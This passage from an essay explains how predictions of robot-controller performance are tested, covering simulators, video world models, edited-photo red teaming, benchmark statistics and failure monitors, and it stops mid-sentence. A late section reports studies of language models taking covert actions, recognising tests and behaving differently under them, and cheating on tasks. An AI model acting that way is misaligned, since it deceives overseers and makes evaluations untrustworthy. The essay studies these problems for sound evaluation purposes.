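Researchers usually judge a simulator by the Pearson correlation $r$ between real and simulated success rates. $r$ is 1 if the results lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated. But a simulator can rank every controller correctly and still have a low $r$ because the relationship is curved. If all the controllers are about equally good, random variation in the real trials can also change $r$ a lot.

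Li and colleagues therefore added a ranking error, the mean maximum rank violation. For each controller $i$, it takes the largest real difference between $i$ and any controller $j$ that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages over all $N$ controllers:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{the simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j\bigr]$$

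Here $R_i$ is the real success rate, and the last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. The penalty for swapping two controllers is therefore small when their real success rates are close. An invented example shows how both measures work.

| Controller | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 40% |

The simulator reverses B and C, which are 10 points apart on the real robot, so the ranking error is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.067$. The correlation is 0.93. Both figures look good, but the simulated success rates are 22 points too low on average. An engineer could use this simulator to reject A, but not to promise that C will succeed 70 per cent of the time.

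SIMPLER's own results are about as good as this. The table gives averages over three tasks and six controllers.

| Predictor of real performance | Correlation | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Error in copying recorded actions | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER with randomly varied appearance | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER with matched appearance | 0.92 | 0.056 |

The check in the first row, which is common in imitation learning, measures how closely a network reproduces recorded actions that it did not train on. It predicts performance poorly, probably because it ignores compounding error. The SIMPLER figures are less conclusive than they look. With only six controllers, a correlation of 0.92 on one task has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.99. Three of the six were also the same network at different stages of training, and a network that has barely begun training is easy to tell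 from a finished one.

The tests with changed surroundings are more convincing. Plain new table tops lowered the success rate by 4 points on the real robot and 2 points in the simulator, while patterned ones lowered it by 25 and 24 points. In the simulator, the open-source controller Octo-Base was also very sensitive to the look of the robot's own arm. It never succeeded with the original simulated arm, but succeeded 29 per cent of the time with one of the recoloured versions. Another controller, RT-1-X, was much less sensitive. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's, which is good evidence because the prediction came before the test.

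SIMPLER can therefore predict the effects of new textures, camera positions and, to some extent, lighting. It mainly covers rigid objects and fixed cameras, and it doesn't reproduce shadows accurately.

### Newer simulators

Building a simulated scene by hand takes a lot of work. Newer simulators reduce this work with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. A program fits the blobs to pictures of the real place and can then show the scene from new angles. With *PolaRiS* (2025), a user scans the room, the robot and the objects, and assembles a test scene from the scans.

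*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends this approach to soft toys and ropes. In a toy-packing task, one controller's success rate peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot, so an engineer could have used the simulator to decide when to stop training. For some other controllers, the simulated success rates followed the same trend as the real ones but differed in level. Some of that difference may be chance, because each stage of training had only 16 to 27 trials. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is 10 to 12 percentage points.

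A simulator should also reproduce how much the real system varies from run to run. In *Using Data-Driven Domain Randomization to Transfer Robust Control Policies to Mobile Robots*, Sheckells, Garimella and colleagues drove a one-fifth-scale car for half an hour and trained a network to predict its motion and the uncertainty of that motion, which grew with speed and sharp steering. They used the network as a simulator to train a controller to follow an oval track and avoid virtual obstacles. They also computed 95 per cent upper bounds on the average penalty per run and on the probability of a collision. In 200 runs with the real car, both figures stayed below the bounds. The bounds did not hold when the researchers instead used a textbook car model with hand-tuned noise.

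So a bound computed in simulation can hold on a real vehicle, but the evidence comes from one vehicle and a small controller with eight adjustable numbers. The half hour of driving was on artificial turf, so the recordings contain no information about how the car slides on ice.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

If a simulator's success rates are too high or too low, a few real trials can measure the error. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pairs each real trial with a simulated one in the same environment, with the same objects in the same places. It then adds the average difference to the simulated success rate:

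$$\hat\mu \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is a simulated result, $Y$ is a real one, $N$ is the number of additional simulated runs and $n$ is the number of pairs. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Astronomers can use it to classify galaxies when people label a few images and a program labels the rest.

Suppose a controller succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. An engineer also runs 50 pairs, with these results:

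| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation succeeds | 33 | 7 |
| Simulation fails | 1 | 9 |

The simulation succeeds 40 times and the robot 34 times, so the average difference is $(1-7)/50 = -0.12$. The estimate is $0.80 - 0.12 = 0.68$, or 68 per cent. The variance of the differences is $8/50 - 0.12^2 = 0.1456$, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1456}{50} + \frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}} \;\approx\; 0.055$$

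The 50 real trials alone also give 68 per cent, but with a standard error of 6.6 points instead of 5.5. Reaching 5.5 with real trials alone would take about 71, so using the simulator saves about 21. More simulated runs would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 75 real trials, because the disagreements within the 50 pairs would remain.

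The two estimates are equal here because the controller succeeds in simulation equally often in the 50 pairs and in the 1,000 other runs. If it had succeeded in only 74 per cent of the 1,000, the 50 environments would seem easier than average, and the estimate would fall to 62 per cent.

Whether the simulator improves the estimate depends on whether it fails in the same environments as the robot. Suppose the simulation still succeeds 40 times and the robot 34 times, but now only the simulation succeeds in 13 pairs and only the robot in 7. The estimate is still 68 per cent, but its standard error rises to 8.9 points, which is larger than if the simulator were ignored. The correction helps only if the differences between simulated and real results vary less than the real results do.

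The SureSim experiments include an example of each kind. A robot arm had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for a successful grasp. One controller was a diffusion policy trained only on picking up a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose controller that follows written instructions, which the researchers had trained further on seven objects.

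| Controller | Correlation within pairs | Average score, robot | Average score, simulation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | None |

In the last row, the simulated average is only 5 points too low, but the simulator didn't help because the few simulated failures were unrelated to the robot's. The simulator helped with the diffusion policy, even though the simulated score is about a quarter too low, because failures in simulation tended to involve the same objects as failures on the robot.

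SureSim computes an interval that is valid for any number of trials, using a betting method similar to the one behind N-SCORE. It doesn't use standard errors, which are only approximate for small samples. For the diffusion policy, 60 physical objects and 700 additional simulated ones gave a 90 per cent interval 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 points for the physical objects alone.

This interval is a statistical guarantee only if the real and the additional simulated environments come from the same distribution. The researchers had about 120 physical objects and took the additional ones from a separate digital collection, because no large set of physical objects with matching digital models exists. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation on copies of the physical objects but 0.77 on the digital collection. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 0.78, although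 the robot's real average was 0.83. The lower figure is a reasonable correction if both collections are fair samples of the same kind of object, but otherwise it is biased in a way the interval does not account for.

SureSim can therefore predict results for new objects similar to those in the real trials. It also corrects for errors in simulated contact, because the real trials include real contact. But it can't correct for conditions that none of the real trials included. An engineer who wants a corrected prediction for dim light has to run some of the pairs in dim light.

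### Video models as test environments

A video model, which is a world model learned from recordings, can replace the physics simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that the cameras would record next. The controller uses these images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

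The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of a controller and five tasks. In familiar surroundings, the video model ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

To test unfamiliar surroundings, the team changed the first picture with an image editor, for example by adding a soft toy or a coloured cloth, and used a second version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras. They then set up the same scenes with real objects. For their best controller, the video model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the ranking error 0.06, but the predicted success rates were again too low. The comparison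 covers only four kinds of change, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in seven.

The videos also show how a controller fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. In another generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In a third, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team reproduced both unsafe behaviours with real props. One such example is enough to show that a controller needs more work, even if the predicted success rates are wrong.

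The model is weakest where objects touch, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Such errors may explain why the predicted success rates are too low, since they can make a run fail that would have succeeded. But errors could also make a prediction too high. For example, a model that has learned mainly from successful grasps might show a slipping glass as firmly held. Many household tasks also take longer than eight seconds, and the team lists consistent videos of a minute or more as a future goal.

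*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that realistic pictures can hide physical errors. It also argues that a world model is useful as a test only if it is sufficiently independent of the controller and covers the conditions of use. Independence is hard to achieve when both learn from similar recordings. If neither set includes a wet glass, the controller may grip one as if it were dry, and the video model may show that grip succeeding.

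SureSim could use a video model in place of its physics simulator and correct the model's predicted success rates in conditions where real trials exist. But the correction may not hold in new conditions. If the predictions are 15 percentage points too low on a plain table, they may be 5 or 30 points too low on a patterned one.

### Predicting failure from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a program that predicts a controller's failures without simulating any movement. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. RoboART estimates how unfamiliar a changed scene is to the controller and treats unfamiliarity as a sign of failure.

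The program starts with photographs from the robot's normal surroundings and edits them according to a written description, such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions of each, and a second AI model picks the best or rejects them all. Each edited picture then goes through the controller's network, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The program measures the distance between this embedding and the closest ones from the training pictures. A large distance means the picture is unlike anything the controller learned from.

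To turn distances into a success rate, the program sets a threshold using pictures of normal conditions. Suppose the controller normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time. The threshold is then the distance that 35 per cent of the normal pictures exceed. For a changed condition $f$, the predicted success rate is

$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited pictures beyond the threshold. If 90 out of 100 edited pictures exceed it, the prediction is 10 per cent. The formula is right for normal conditions by construction, but there is no theoretical reason why it should hold for others.

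Majumdar and colleagues tested it on two controllers for a robot arm that picks up objects. They varied twelve conditions, including the colour of the light, the colour and height of the table, whether objects partly hid others, and whether a person stood nearby. They ran at least 20 real trials for each controller under each condition.

| | Hybrid controller | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
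| Correlation between predicted and real rankings | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

Some of this error comes from noise in the 20 real trials. Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within that noise, which is fair for the first controller. But the average gap between the measured and true success rates over 20 trials is at most 9 points, and noise of that size explains less than half of the second controller's 19-point error.

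Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the real success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more, which few people would have guessed.

The researchers also repeated the predictions with real photographs of the changed conditions instead of edited ones. The average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than before. The comparison is rough because there were only about 20 photographs per condition, but it suggests that unrealistic editing is not the main source of error. The assumption that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure probably contributes more.

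Even rough predictions can show where more training would help. The researchers recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART had ranked as worst for the hybrid controller. After further training, its success rate was two to seven times as high as before in those conditions, and two to five times as high under other lighting and table colours for which they had recorded no new demonstrations.

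The method can only predict the effects of visible changes. If someone fills an empty can with sand, the prediction stays the same because the can looks the same. The edited pictures can also be unrealistic, since changing the lighting doesn't move the shadows and an added object may be inconsistent between camera views. The prediction uses only pictures from the start of a run, so it can't account for problems that arise later, such as an object slipping out of the gripper.

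### Wear and people

The effects of wear, such as a smooth gripper or a loose joint, are hard to predict with any of these methods, because wear often changes a robot's movements without changing what its cameras record. An engineer can lower the friction in a physics simulator and rerun the tests, but must think to do so and know roughly how worn the gripper will be. A video model can show the effects of wear only if its training recordings include worn robots. Real trials with a new robot don't show these effects either, so a SureSim correction based on them would be out of date after a year of use.

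People pose a different problem because they react to the robot. They reach past it, move things out of its way or try to confuse it. Adding a person to a scene with an image editor gives useful information about how the controller reacts, but doesn't show how the person would react to the robot. None of these studies tests whether the predictions hold when people do react. People may also change their behaviour as they get used to the robot, as drivers did around self-driving cars, and recordings made before it arrived can't show that change.

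## Testing the predictions across environments

Suppose a company predicts that its robot arm will clear the table in 70 per cent of runs in an unfamiliar office kitchen. The figure may come from a simulator, a video model or edited photographs. The developers of these methods have mostly checked them in a few conditions they chose themselves. Anyone who relies on the figure therefore needs a separate test, in which someone writes down the prediction, runs the robot in kitchens that were not used to produce it, and counts the successes.

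### The procedure

Testers begin by listing the factors that vary from one kitchen to the next. According to *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, described below, varies seven: camera position, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. For a physical robot, the list also needs to include properties a camera doesn't show, such as the weight of a cup or the friction of a worn gripper.

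The testers then draw environments at random from everything the prediction covers. If it covers 300 office kitchens, a random-number generator should pick the 20 to test, because people tend to pick kitchens with good light and easy parking. A random sample rarely isolates the effect of a single factor, so to find out whether lighting matters, the testers also need pairs of runs that differ only in lighting.

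They must also hold out whole kitchens, not just some of the runs in each. If the company used 30 runs in one kitchen to make its prediction, another 30 runs there show how consistent the robot is in that kitchen, but little about how it will perform in kitchens it has never seen. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about objects, that support for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of runs.

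Before the first run, the company freezes the controller, the prediction, the definition of success, the number of runs and the analysis. For example, before the main experiment in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study of a robot controller that writes out its reasoning, the researchers predicted in writing that a certain loss of performance would be between 5 and 15 percentage points. They also decided in advance to average the 60 runs on each of ten tasks and to treat the ten averages, rather than the 600 individual runs, as the observations.

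The computer used to run a simulation can affect the outcome. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, repeated a simulated run on a different processor with the same controller, starting state and random seed. The simulator's internal state diverged at the first step, the camera images at step 54, the robot's commands at step 58 and the recorded outcome at step 88. Repeating the test should therefore reproduce the success rate, within the margin of chance, but not necessarily every run.

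During the test, operators shouldn't know which controller is running or what success rate the company predicted. An operator who expects a failure may give up on a slow run too soon. Running the trials in random order keeps any drift in conditions from favouring one controller.

### Scoring the predictions

The table shows invented results for five kitchens with 20 runs in each. The 90 per cent prediction interval should contain the observed success rate nine times out of ten.

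| Kitchen | Predicted | 90% interval | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60–100% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 50–90% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40–80% | 35% |
| D | 50% | 30–70% | 45% |
| E | 40% | 20–60% | 30% |

The bias is the average predicted rate minus the average observed rate. Here it is 11 points, so the company was too optimistic. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the observed result, here four out of five. To check the ranking, the testers compare the kitchens in pairs. The company correctly predicted the better kitchen in nine of the ten pairs, all except C and D.

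Predictions are calibrated if the average result matches the prediction at every level, so that kitchens predicted to achieve 80 per cent average 80, and those predicted to achieve 40 average 40. A set of predictions can have no bias and still be badly calibrated. If the company predicts 90 per cent for one kitchen and 50 for another, and the robot achieves 70 in both, the errors cancel out. Even perfectly calibrated predictions may not help anyone decide where to install the robot. If it averages 70 per cent over all kitchens, for example, the company can achieve perfect calibration by predicting 70 for every kitchen.

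A company can also achieve perfect coverage by giving every kitchen an interval from 0 to 100 per cent, so testers should report the width of the intervals as well. Chance limits how narrow the intervals can be. With 20 runs and a true success rate of 70 per cent, an interval has to extend about 17 points either side of 70 to contain the observed rate nine times out of ten, even if the company knows the true rate exactly.

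Five kitchens are too few to judge coverage. Suppose the testers visit 20, and the observed rate falls inside the interval in 14 of them. With correct 90 per cent intervals they would expect 18. The probability of 14 or fewer is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{14}\binom{20}{i}\,0.9^{\,i}\,0.1^{\,20-i} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1 per cent, so the intervals are almost certainly too narrow. A result of 16 would be unremarkable, since correct intervals do that badly 13 per cent of the time.

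Twenty kitchens are not enough to detect moderate overconfidence reliably. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the testers would reject the intervals if 15 or fewer results fell inside them. If the true coverage were 80 per cent instead of 90, they would do so only 37 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the kitchens are independent, but six misses in one building may all have the same cause, such as dim ceiling lights.

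### How much 200 trials are worth

Like the braking trials on one wet afternoon, runs in the same kitchen aren't independent. Statisticians measure the dependence with the within-environment correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the kitchen makes no difference and 1 if every run in a kitchen ends the same way. For $K$ environments with $m$ trials in each, the equivalent number of independent trials is

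$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K\,m}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

With 10 kitchens, 20 trials in each and a correlation of 0.3, this gives $200/6.7$, or about 30. If the robot succeeds in 70 per cent of the trials, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 16 points, compared with 6 points for 200 independent trials. A correlation of 0.3 is quite plausible. It occurs, for example, if the robot succeeds 77 per cent of the time in half the kitchens and 23 per cent in the other half.

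More trials in the same ten kitchens would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 33 independent trials. Spreading the 200 trials over 50 kitchens, with four in each, would make them equivalent to 105 independent trials.

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) turns this into a planning rule. The number of randomly drawn set-ups a test needs depends on how much the set-ups differ in difficulty, how noisy single trials are and how precise the result must be. The table applies the rule to the kitchens with success rates of 77 and 23 per cent, for a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

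| Trials per kitchen | Kitchens needed | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 5 | 43 | 215 |
| 20 | 33 | 660 |

One trial per kitchen requires the fewest trials but the most travel. If moving the robot takes a day and a trial takes five minutes, running 20 trials in each of 33 kitchens takes the least time of the three plans.

A large set of robot tests from late 2026 shows how strong the correlation can be. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called LingBot-VLA v2 on five tasks for one robot arm and ran it 25 times on each. It opened a drawer every time and never put a marker in its holder. On the other three tasks it succeeded in 20, 36 and 48 per cent of trials. The average across all five was 40.8 per cent, with a reported standard error of 3.2 points.

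That standard error is right for the average over these five tasks. To predict performance on a sixth task of the same kind, we have to treat the tasks as the sample, and the spread between them gives a standard error of about 17 points. The 125 trials then give only as much information as eight or nine independent trials would.

### Blind trials at Toyota

Few robot studies have met these standards. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested learned controllers on real robots. None reported confidence intervals or tests on paired trials.

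The survey contrasts them with a study by Toyota Research Institute, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). A large behaviour model is a single network that learns many manipulation tasks. The Toyota team trained these models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained them further on one task at a time. The team compared them with networks that had learned only that task.

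The researchers ran 1,800 real trials, blind and in random order, with 50 for each combination of task, controller and condition. In simulation, they ran 200 for most combinations. They tested each controller in familiar conditions and again after deliberately changing the surroundings or objects.

On 16 simulated tasks from the original training, the large models were significantly better on three in familiar conditions and on ten in changed conditions. A company that tested only in familiar conditions would have seen little reason to prefer them. The physical results are less clear. The large models were significantly better on two of three tasks in familiar conditions and on two of five in changed conditions. Fifty trials per controller are too few to detect modest differences, so the lack of a significant difference on the other physical tasks does not show that the controllers are equally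 good.

The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50 per cent, because differences between controllers are easiest to see at that level. The success rates are therefore poor predictions of how the robots would do in ordinary use. The reported uncertainty also leaves out variation between training runs.

### Comparisons at many sites

A single laboratory can test controllers in only a limited number of environments, so *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among seven universities and research institutions that own the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two controllers at random and gives the local tester only their network addresses, so the tester doesn't know which is which. The tester chooses a task, arranges the scene and runs both controllers one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The tester then gives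 each a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which did better.

A statistical model combines these verdicts into a ranking. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each controller an ability $\theta$ and sets

$$\Pr[\text{A beats B}] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Two controllers of equal ability each win half the time, and a difference of 1 in ability gives the better one a 73 per cent chance of winning. The model assumes that all comparisons are made under the same conditions, but a task that is too hard for both controllers gives almost no information about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty.

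Testers made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven controllers on one task. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five controllers on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed better with the ranking from all these runs than did the ranking from a conventional evaluation, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per controller.

This check favours RoboArena because the two rankings it compares come from the same tasks and places, and the full set of runs includes the paired ones. It is good evidence that testers can save effort by running only two controllers per task, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold at an eighth university.

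RoboColosseum, which builds on RoboArena, tests that better. Between mid-September and late October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They used several types of robot and eight controllers, three of which were general-purpose AI models. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites in half at random, ranked the controllers using each half, and counted how many pairs of controllers were in the same order in both rankings. This holds out whole sites, as the procedure above requires.

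For two of the robots, the rankings agreed on about 85 per cent of the pairs. For the third, a cheap arm called SO-101, they agreed on only 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two random rankings. A company choosing a controller for that arm therefore could not rely on a ranking from other sites.

Their data also show that results can carry over poorly when the controller changes. They ranked five controllers twice on each of three robots, once without training for the test tasks and once after training on 100 demonstrations per task. The two rankings agreed on the order of only 13 of 30 pairs of controllers, slightly fewer than expected by chance, so the first ranking was useless for predicting the second. On one arm, the controller that ranked last before the extra training ranked first after it. The two sets of tests also used different tasks, starting networks and scores, so the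 extra training may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

A ranking can also be stable when performance is poor. No controller completed more than 13 per cent of the tasks in any of six categories. The success rate was 31 per cent on tasks that the operators rated as easy and 0.4 per cent on the hardest.

### LIBERO and its perturbed versions

Most published comparisons of robot controllers still use simulation, often the LIBERO benchmark. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes it as 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm with written instructions. Developers usually train a controller on its demonstrations and then test it from a fixed set of starting states. Several recent controllers succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

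The 97 per cent figure is an accurate prediction for the same simulated scenes. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states from the program that had produced the official ones and ran three controllers 10,000 times each. The success rates all changed by less than one percentage point.

Changes to the scenes have much larger effects. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings, and controllers that had scored above 90 per cent fell to 0.0 per cent. They concluded that the controllers had memorised sequences of actions and the layout of the scenes. At least one controller declined less on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the seven factors listed above. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75 per cent of the standard runs and 80.03 per cent of 10,030 altered ones. The two results don't contradict each other,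 because the controllers and the alterations differ.

Jiang and colleagues point out that such changes take a controller outside its training conditions, so a drop may only show that it generalises poorly. That is already a problem for a buyer, but they also found a drop within the training conditions. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, a robot receives five instructions in a row, and the official test always places the blocks in the same positions. When the researchers varied the positions within the range used in training, the best of three controllers completed an average of 3.14 instructions, down from 4.17. The share of runs with all five completed fell from 71 to 46 per cent.

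A high LIBERO score also isn't evidence that a controller understands instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network that receives a code for the task instead of the instruction. It scored between 98.8 and 100 per cent on three of LIBERO's four usual sets of tasks and 92.4 per cent on the fourth. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with more varied objects and scenes, the same kind of network reached about 60 per cent, while the best published controllers reached 96 per cent.

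### Gains too small to prove

When most controllers score around 97 per cent, the differences between them are small. Suppose an old controller succeeds in 485 of 500 runs and a new one in 490, from the same starting states. If the new controller succeeds in every run the old one did and in five more, only five outcomes differ. The test statistic is about $5/\sqrt{5} = 2.2$, above the 1.645 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. But if the two controllers fail in entirely different runs, 25 outcomes differ and the statistic is about $5/\sqrt{25} = 1$, which is not significant.

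Most papers publish only the totals, so a reader can't tell which of these happened. Jiang and colleagues checked whether each claimed improvement over the previous best result would be statistically significant under every pattern of outcomes that fits the published totals. That was true of only 19.8 per cent of the claims on LIBERO, compared with 53.3 per cent on RoboCasa and 73.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0.

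Many of the other four in five improvements on LIBERO may be real, but nobody can confirm that from the published figures. Developers could settle most of these cases without new experiments by publishing the outcome of every run.

Apparent gains sometimes prove statistically insignificant when researchers test them. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified controller averaged 90.9 per cent on LIBERO and the original averaged 87.9. The p-value was 0.561, so two equally good controllers would show a gap at least this large more than half the time.

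Correlation between runs also affects the uncertainty here. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a gain of 0.47 percentage points from 6,000 runs per controller, three from each of 2,000 starting scenes. The 95 per cent interval for the gain is 0.12 to 0.82 points when each scene counts as one sample, and widens to 0.07 to 0.98 points when each task does.

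### How tests mislead

Testers who choose environments after seeing the results can make almost any prediction look correct. In the 20-kitchen test, 14 results fell inside their intervals. If the company persuades the testers to exclude three of the failures as "unrepresentative", perhaps because of a flickering lamp or an unusual table, the score becomes 14 out of 17. Even correct intervals would contain 14 or fewer of 17 results about 24 per cent of the time, so the remaining results are little evidence against the company's intervals. Each exclusion may sound reasonable by itself, so the testers should write down the grounds for excluding a kitchen before they start, and report the results with and without the exclusions.

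Vague definitions of success cause similar trouble. One of the RoboColosseum tasks is to close a laptop. A controller called MolmoAct2 closed the lid fully or almost fully in 24 of 25 trials, but fully in only seven, so its success rate is 96 or 28 per cent depending on whether "almost" counts. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot washing a cup. It can make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, so the testers need a way to check that the cup is clean.

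The time limit is also part of the definition. In the Toyota study, robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, contrary to the team's expectation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, while the laboratory operator decided when to stop. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. Without that check, they might have blamed the simulator's physics.

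Developers can also use the test itself to pick the best of several training stages, since LIBERO has no separate scenes for choosing. Jiang and colleagues did this openly with their small network. The best stages averaged 97.6 per cent, compared with 95.1 per cent for the final stages. That difference is larger than many improvements that papers report on LIBERO.

Training data can be too close to the test in the same way. SimplerEnv, the benchmark based on the SIMPLER simulator, doesn't restrict what developers train on. A large controller called X-VLA had succeeded in 92 of the benchmark's 96 standard runs. Jiang and colleagues trained four much smaller networks, one for each task, on simulated demonstrations that started within millimetres of the official test positions. Together they succeeded in 91. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which controller would work in a new place.

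### When the controller is a language model

Language-model agents, which act by writing text, code and commands, can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Robot arms mostly don't have this problem. When an agent does behave differently, success in the test doesn't predict its behaviour in use, however many environments the testers sample, because all the test environments share a feature that real ones lack.

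*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* is a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

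One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and another is to change the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it were not being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues tried the second in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025). They first trained a model to write its code in a particular style only when it recognised a test. They then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which made it write in its usual style even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The method can therefore work on a model with a known, planted habit, but it is harder to check on a model whose behaviour outside tests is unknown.

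Cheating can also make an agent's performance hard to measure. METR, a research organisation, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

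The measured time horizon is lower if cheating runs count as failures than if they count as successes. For a customer who wants the work done, cheating is a failure, so the lower figure is the more useful prediction. For someone judging whether the model could do something dangerous, the lower figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

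## Keeping the promise valid in service, and what regulators ask for

A prediction that passes its test has been checked only for one version of the controller, under the conditions of that test. After release, the conditions change, and usually the controller does too. Engineers therefore need a monitor that detects problems, a person or backup system that can take over, and a rule for deciding which evidence to renew after each update.

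### Monitoring a controller at work

A monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far each camera image is from the training images, as RoboART does before release. This requires no examples of failure, but the controller doesn't always fail in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a person standing near the robot.

A monitor can also be trained to predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers run the controller on many tasks, label each run as a success or a failure, and train a detector on the recordings. During a new run, the detector repeatedly outputs a score for how likely the run is to fail. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The detector is meant to work on tasks that are new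 to the controller, which is possible only if failures on different tasks produce similar patterns in the recordings.

An alarm also has to come in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres for every second the alarm is delayed, and an alarm that sounds after a robot has dropped a glass is useless. A test of a monitor should therefore report how early the monitor raised the alarm, as well as how many failures it caught and how many successful runs it interrupted.

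### A threshold from 99 runs

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. In the simplest version, an engineer collects $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the detector and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, with

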